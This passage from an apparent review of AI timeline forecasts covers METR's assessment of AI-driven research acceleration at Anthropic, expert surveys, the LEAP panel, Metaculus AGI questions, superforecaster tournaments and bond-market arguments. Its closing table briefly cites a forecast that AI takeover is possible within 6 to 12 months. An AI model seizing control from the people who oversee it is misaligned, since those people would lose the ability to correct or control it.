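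They had expected progress to slow. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown more likely than not within a year or two, because companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. That rapid scaling could not continue once reinforcement learning took up most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's essay on the January revision, also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Instead progress sped up, by an amount Kokotajlo had thought about 4% likely. The largest single reason for the new forecasts was a report from METR about Anthropic. Mowshowitz also shortened his timelines, but he thought the group had gone slightly too far and put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%.

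### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure about broader work.

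The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score, including models the company had not released, has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped them and contributed little entirely on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had answered with little thought, and a programmer who works 12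 times faster doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster if experiments still have to wait for computing power.

METR's main estimate may also be too high. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. The size of the increase also depends on the index's units, because ten points may not represent the same gain in ability at every level. But METR noted that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

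Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

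Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it had not yet reached the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

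Whether the acceleration will continue matters even more for forecasts. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Pretraining perplexity is another way to track the pace of progress. It measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI shared how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. A similar record from Anthropic wouldn't depend on benchmark scores, so it could help show whether the acceleration there is just a quirk of the company's index.

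Under the scaling law behind the Direct Approach, two successive tenfold increases in compute shrink a gap of 1 in prediction error to 0.7 and then to 0.49, so steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller improvements. Growing improvements would mean that developers were adding compute faster or finding better training methods. Forecasters couldn't tell from the improvements alone whether AI or people had found those methods, and it isn't clear how much a model's research ability improves when its predictions do.

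### Do benchmarks overstate progress on real research?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts start from the wrong measurements. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

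For OpenAI, the benchmark estimate is almost nine hours, which is also what four-month doublings from Mythos Preview would have given by October. Reaching a working month from 16 minutes takes 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, starting from 16 minutes moves the date from March 2028 to November 2029.

A delay of 20 months would not rule out short timelines. Naam's stronger claim is that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly than benchmark horizons. The 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much less between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the doubling time for real tasks were seven months, the real-world horizon would not reach a working month until March 2032, and the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons would keep widening.

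METR accepts part of this argument. Its tasks are self-contained and it scores most of them automatically, whereas real work involves colleagues, unstated aims and results that no program can grade. METR has also found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests. The people METR times on its tasks are also new to the code, and someone who knew it well might be up to ten times faster. Removing that factor of ten from the OpenAI comparison leaves a gap of about threefold, or less than two doublings.

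The AI Futures Project had allowed for the gap differently, by requiring a very long benchmark horizon for AC. If real horizons are 33 times shorter, Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year (about 2,000 hours) corresponds to about 60 hours of real work. His forecast is therefore compatible with a constant gap but not a widening one, because the required benchmark horizon would then keep rising. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the gap is widening, especially since staff may give AI harder work as they come to trust it. But the finding suggests that forecasters should be cautious about extending benchmark trends.

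Results from Epoch AI support the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration comes from what companies train models to do, and may not extend to other work.

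Naam also disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This conflicts with METR's guess of 80%. It doesn't directly contradict METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster, because Anthropic could have spent more on experiments, staff or data. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to determine how much AI contributed.

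Even if METR's guess is right, AI that speeds up researchers can't necessarily replace them. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In the terms of the AI Futures Model, AI may be well into the first stage but still weak at research taste, the skill that defines the second. There is some evidence that this skill is improving quickly. The August update cited unpublished early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. For SAR to arrive in 2027, AI would have to go from mainly assisting human researchers to outdoing the best of them in little more than a year, which is a much larger step than extending the trend in coding.

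## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Even the most detailed timeline model relies on judgements about how much AI can already do and how hard the remaining steps will be. Surveys ask people directly when transformative AI will arrive. Most respondents have no model of their own, so their answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Surveys are still useful because they reach thousands of researchers who would not otherwise publish a forecast.

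### Four surveys by AI Impacts

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. Their 170 respondents included people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, as well as some of the field's most cited researchers. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", the easier version of the milestone, around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. People who attend AGI conferences presumably take AGI seriously already, so it is hard to know how typical these views were.

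AI Impacts reduced this problem by inviting every author it could contact who had recently published in leading venues. It ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two surveys covered two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues report that researchers from the added venues held similar views to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

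| Survey | Responses | Response rate | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. It published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers, so respondents answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026.

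Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 come from researchers moving the date earlier, mostly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median date for FAOL moved less steadily and was later in 2022 than in 2016.

The early part of the curve moved much less than the middle. In 2022 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2027. For FAOL, respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2037.

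Respondents also date particular tasks, such as folding laundry or coding a payment website. AI Impacts asked about 32 of these in both 2022 and 2023. The median dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The shift was smaller than the 13-year shift for HLMI partly because respondents already expected most tasks to be feasible within ten years, so those dates couldn't move 13 years earlier. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about HLMI more than about the steps towards it.

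The HLMI date is also not a date for TAI. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Someone who expects HLMI in 2042 could therefore expect the transformation much later.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns half its respondents to give probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half to give years for fixed probabilities. Answers in both formats are points on the same cumulative probability curve, so the two should produce about the same median.

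In the 2023 survey, forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed by question format. Respondents asked to supply years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, around 2040, while those asked to supply probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057. Because the samples were large and respondents were randomly assigned to a format, the format almost certainly caused most of the difference. The published median of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found an effect in the same direction.

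Nobody has established why this happens. The choice of years may work as a hint. A respondent who sees 50 years listed next to 10 and 20 may conclude that several decades is a normal answer.

The format effect is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it doesn't explain that shift, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of formats both times. Even the format that produced later forecasts in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

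Question format affects comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the format that produces earlier dates, which partly explains why their median of 2040 is earlier than AI Impacts' 2047. AI Impacts' respondents who answered in the same format also gave about 2040, but for a much harder milestone. This suggests that researchers came to expect faster progress over the eleven years between the surveys.

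The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 people the HLMI question, which is about tasks, and 774 people the FAOL question, which is about occupations. The medians were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions also differ in that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

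The FAOL question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated and dated that too. Someone who has just dated such a job to 2110 can hardly give an earlier year for all jobs. People who answered the HLMI question had no such reminder of the hardest cases, so they may have pictured typical tasks and answered too early. The series may also have led the other group to dwell on one job that is hard to automate and answer too late. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people to name and date the hardest task before they answer the HLMI question.

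A third set of questions gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. An area that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need 20 more at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, this projection is for a single area of AI, and HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human-level performance.

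Neither question is clearly the right one, so quoting only the HLMI median makes researchers look more confident of an early date than they are. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) merges the 2023 answers to both questions into one curve, which reaches a probability of 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103.

### Who answers

A 10% response rate can bias a survey's results substantially, but only if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. For example, if half of respondents expect HLMI by 2042 but only 40% of non-respondents do, the share among everyone invited is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40%, or 41%.

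Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, with the 2023 survey as an example. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end, so people did not leave in large numbers once they saw what the survey was about.

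Low response rates are also normal for surveys of this size. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. A similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expect HLMI sooner than others do, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the median earlier. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only around a tenth of those invited.

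Grace thinks people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part in the survey. They can't be a large share of the sample, since only 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or hardly at all gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample. This is a good answer to criticism of the survey's risk figures, such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. It is less helpful for timelines, because groups that give the same risk estimate may still expect different dates.

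AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented on its invitation list, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws on. Since company leaders expect AGI much sooner than published researchers do, this probably makes the median forecasts later. Sarma and colleagues suggest a possible bias in the other direction, because people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve.

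None of the measured differences suggests that low response rates make the forecast dates much too early. Any remaining bias is probably smaller than the effect of question wording, which can move the median by decades.

A newer poll gives much earlier dates but surveyed far fewer people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About two-thirds of respondents said AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%).

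Yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 people must be in both groups, and they either expect the breakthrough very soon or answered inconsistently. Researchers may well have become more bullish since December 2024, but this poll can't show by how much, because its definition of AGI is far easier to meet than HLMI's.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts surveys mostly different people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, instead surveys the same panel every month about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP.

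LEAP's experts are a broader group than the authors AI Impacts surveyed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. In addition, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

The panel gave its AGI dates in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A footnote gives a different definition, which requires AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority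 of non-physical work and sets no limit on cost. The first definition accompanies the published results.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they would do so by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year on the same assumption was 2047.

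### From a conditional date to an overall one

In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute gives 2050 as the experts' median date. It is easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by then, but the date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. To include it, one multiplies each conditional probability by 0.8:

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
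| If the panel agrees before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). This is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall median at about 2057. If the superforecasters' answers have a similar spread, their overall median is about 2054.

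This calculation treats the group medians as if they were one person's answers, which may be misleading. For example, three panellists might give chances of 95%, 80% and 40%, and conditional medians of 2035, 2050 and 2070. If the most confident panellist gives the earliest year and the least confident gives the latest, the middle panellist's overall median is about 2057. If instead the panellist who says 95% gives 2050, the one who says 80% gives 2070 and the one who says 40% gives 2035, the group medians are still 80% and 2050. But the three overall medians are then about 2052, the late 2070s and none before 2100, so the middle one is the late 2070s.

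The first pattern seems more plausible, since people who are sure AGI will arrive tend to expect it sooner. That makes 2057 a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

LEAP's experts give a later date than AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI in December 2024, although they answered 16 months later and their milestone is easier because it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. The mix of professions may partly explain the later date, and so may the wording. LEAP's definition requires success in "every primarily non-physical occupation", which is closer to the FAOL question than to the HLMI one.

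### Predicting what the panel will say

Another possible reason is that LEAP's question depends on agreement among its panellists. There is no accepted test for AGI, so the institute has them predict when more than half of them will say that AGI exists. That could be some years after the first system meets the definition or, in principle, before then if the panel were too easily impressed. Such a disagreement might last for some time, since about a fifth of respondents to the Cybernews poll think AGI is already here and most of the rest do not.

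An earlier LEAP question used the panel as a judge in a more confusing way. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The institute first reported the experts' average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability they gave that scenario.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had announced the panel in *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out that these are different quantities. Suppose *P* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share *s* is then:

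*s* = *P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*

Rearranging gives *P* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). If *s* is 23% and *a* is 70%, the probability of rapid progress is 33% when *b* is zero but only 6% when *b* is 20%. The answer is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the panel would be unanimous whether or not progress was rapid.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both its report and the forum post. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not address one critic's further objection that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left no suitable option for a person who expected less.

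The AGI question avoids the first mistake because it asks for the probability of a single event, that a majority of the panel will agree. The answer is a genuine probability, even though the event is a change in opinion.

### Impact and the expected pace of progress

In the same wave, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together are close to the definition of TAI. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and an 11% chance to level 10, a total of 35%. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%.

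Surprisingly, this is higher than the chance the experts gave AGI of arriving by the same year. Interpolating the conditional curve gives 27% by 2040, or about 22% overall. Some panellists may think AI could transform society without meeting the strict AGI definition, or before most of the panel agreed that it had. The figures also summarise the group differently. A few people who are nearly certain of a huge effect pull up an average but barely change a median.

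LEAP first asked about impact in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the rise can't come from a change in who responded. But most changed their forecasts only slightly, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, at a rate of one every seven months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about as many, but the experts allowed three to four years for it. This implies that the doubling time would lengthen to between two and a half and just over three years.

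The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months. These are medians of separate questions, so any given panellist may not have held exactly this view. Still, METR's recent trend is a doubling about every four months, and an expected slowdown would help explain why the experts put AGI so late. METR published its figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed, too late for most panellists to use. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd later scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower progress than the experts.

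LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June, did not update the AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers dangers such as authoritarianism, and panellists answered many of its questions assuming a particular speed of AI progress. Those answers help estimate how much danger fast progress would add, but not how likely fast progress is.

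## Forecasting crowds, superforecasters and individual forecasts

AI Impacts and LEAP choose whom to ask, whereas anyone with an account can enter a forecast on Metaculus. About 1,800 people have forecast on one of its two main AGI questions, and about 1,900 on the other. Newspapers and reviews often quote the resulting dates as when forecasters expect AGI, but the dates depend a good deal on how the site combines predictions and on what it counts as AGI.

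### How Metaculus combines predictions

A user answers a date question by entering a probability curve over the possible years, and can revise it at any time. Users earn points for accuracy, which gives them a reason to update their forecasts when there is news.

Metaculus keeps only each user's latest curve and numbers these curves from oldest to newest. It then averages them, weighting the *n*th curve in proportion to e^√*n*. The published median is the date at which this average reaches 50%.

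This rule heavily favours recent forecasts. If all 1,900 curves still count, the newest has twice the weight of the one 60 places before it, so the latest 60 people carry about half the total weight and the latest 190 carry about 90%. The effective crowd is much smaller than 1,900, and a few dozen people with strong views can move the median noticeably.

### What the two questions count as AGI

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. Its criteria appear in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the title under which it opened in January 2020. The harder question, about "general" AI, opened that August, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria for a play-money prediction market. In both cases a single system has to pass all four tests:

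| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust Winograd test, which involves working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad set of exam questions |
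| Mathematics or coding | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, counting one answer per problem |
| Games or robotics | Learning to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |

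The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its answers in one test and report its progress in another, so a bundle of four specialist programs doesn't qualify. Either question can resolve through a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developer. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

Criteria like these let strangers agree on whether the event has happened, but they make the target much narrower. Each test captures only a small part of what people mean by AGI, and some include conditions that have little to do with ability. For example, a company that trains a model on much of the internet will probably exceed the limit of ten SAT exams in its training data without meaning to, so the model could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. Few companies also have a commercial reason to teach a model to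 play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

80,000 Hours points out that the harder definition can be both too strict and too lenient. The model car test makes it too strict, since an AI could do most remote jobs without controlling a robot. But none of the four tests involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Another Metaculus question suggests how much this matters. Its 357 forecasters give a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding those 28 months to the latest median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from different groups don't add exactly, but it would be strange for superintelligence to arrive before an AI that can build a model car. Some forecasters are probably allowing for slow progress in robotics, or for the chance that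 nobody runs the tests.

*Forecasting AGI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a Manifold market that avoids these problems by using a looser definition: AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a person can. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI but, as with LEAP's question, traders are partly predicting how someone will judge whether the definition has been met.

### How the medians have moved

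| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | — |
| February 2025 | — | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | — |
| February 2026 | — | 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | — |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast date for weakly general AI was about 25 years earlier in mid-2023 than in the first forecasts. Most of that change had happened by October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

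January 2026 passed without a qualifying system, and the median date for weakly general AI is now 20 months later than it was in mid-2023. But the expected wait has fallen from about two and a half years to about one. The median date for general AI moved later during 2025, then more than two years earlier after February 2026.

The latest Metaculus distributions are still wide. For general AI, the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Manifold's copy of the same question has shown an expected date of 2036, which may still be consistent with the Metaculus forecast. Manifold's figure is a mean, and a small chance of a date late in the century can pull a mean years past the median.

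### Two groups of superforecasters

In late 2022 and early 2023, two groups of people with good forecasting records gave very different answers about AGI. If they had agreed, that would have helped us decide how far to trust an open crowd like Metaculus.

The larger group took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Convergence Analysis cited. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

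The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages effort, but it rewards a correct guess of the group's opinion even when that opinion is wrong.

One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Here are the median answers beside the averages from Samotsvety, whose milestone was the adversarial Turing test:

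| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% |

The groups' forecasts are fairly close by 2100, so they disagree mainly about whether AGI will arrive early in the century. At most 15 experts answered this question, and some specialised in nuclear or biological risks, so the middle row is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

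Discussion during the tournament did not bring the groups' forecasts closer together. On a separate question about the date of "advanced AI", the spread of the superforecasters' medians fell by 38% during the tournament, while that of the nine AI experts who answered grew by 35%. The superforecasters ended with a median of 2060 and the wider group of experts with 2046. The milestone was similar to Metaculus' general AI, but *Montezuma's Revenge* replaced the model car, which made it easier. 80,000 Hours nevertheless lists the two definitions as the same.

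The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the question. Interpolating between their figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2070 that AGI exists. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only 13% for AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. They gave 3.8% for TAI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, but only 3% for such a year by 2100. A consistent forecast can't give a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070. Hadshar notes that the survey, unlike the tournament, offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion.

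Samotsvety's forecasts changed quickly. In September 2022 its members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. Epoch AI then asked them for an update, and eight of them met on 21 January 2023. Their new average reached 50% in about 2041, so in four months the chance of AGI by the early 2040s had risen from about a third to a half. (The 28% by 2030 that 80,000 Hours gives for this team matches Epoch AI's refitted curve; the team's own average was 31%.)

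ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fell between the tournament and Samotsvety's update, but it can't explain the whole difference. In autumn 2022, Samotsvety's forecast of 32% by 2042 was already well above the tournament superforecasters' 20.5% by 2050. The milestones differed, and Samotsvety's members knew more about AI and were more interested in it, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects better information.

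### What markets can show

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to correct a bad forecast, but the incentive is weaker when the payout is far off. Astral Codex Ten points out that gamblers don't want to wait fifty years to be paid.

The price of a long-term prediction market contract can stay far from the probability traders assign to the event, because trading ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050, and a trader thinks this is 60% likely. Buying at 40 cents gives an expected return of only 1.7% a year over 24 years. If safe bonds pay 4%, the trader should buy only below 23 cents. The opposite contract, which pays if AGI does not arrive by 2050, is worth buying only when the first contract costs more than 84 cents. Between 23 and 84 cents, the trader has no reason to buy either contract. For a contract that settles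 in one year, the same range is only 58 to 62 cents. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders tie up.

Bond markets already deal in periods of decades. In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula describes the first effect:

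*r* = ρ + γ × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer money now to money later, *g* is expected growth in consumption and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the interest rate by eight percentage points. A greater risk of extinction also raises the interest rate, but by raising ρ.

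Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. Thirty-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded only about 1.6% at the end of 2022, so they concluded that markets did not expect TAI within about 30 years.

Low interest rates are decent evidence that investors weren't confident of TAI, but poor evidence that they thought it very unlikely. In the extreme case, money is worthless after TAI arrives because everyone is either very rich or dead. If the chance of arrival before a bond matures is *p*, the bond then loses a fraction *p* of its value, and over *T* years its yield rises by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*. A 50% chance within 30 years adds 2.3 percentage points to a thirty-year yield, but a 20% chance adds only 0.7, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. A ten-year bond gives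 a sharper test, since a 50% chance within ten years would add 6.9 points to its yield.

Several replies question whether rates would rise even this much. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Money might also be especially valuable after TAI, if people who own capital gain most of the new wealth or influence. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Investors may have become less optimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes, but the result also fits a rise in precautionary saving.

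Others reply that investors may be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that anyone who foresees higher interest rates can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors come to agree, without waiting for TAI. That makes a large mistake less likely, but someone who is right ten years before other investors could still run out of money before they agree. And if most investors share the wider public's doubts about AI, bond prices add little to what surveys already show.

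### Named individuals

Individual forecasters can explain their reasoning, which a market price or pooled median doesn't reveal, and they may know things the public doesn't. Two earlier forecasts became influential for this reason. Karnofsky gave a median of about 2060, drawing on Cotra's model, Davidson's priors and the surveys, and Cotra later gave her own median of 2040. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited Karnofsky's forecasts and Cotra's report as grounds for shorter timelines, so their views also influenced forecasts that others might take for independent evidence.

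Both medians now look late beside most of those that prominent people gave in the autumn of 2026:

| Person | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
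| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

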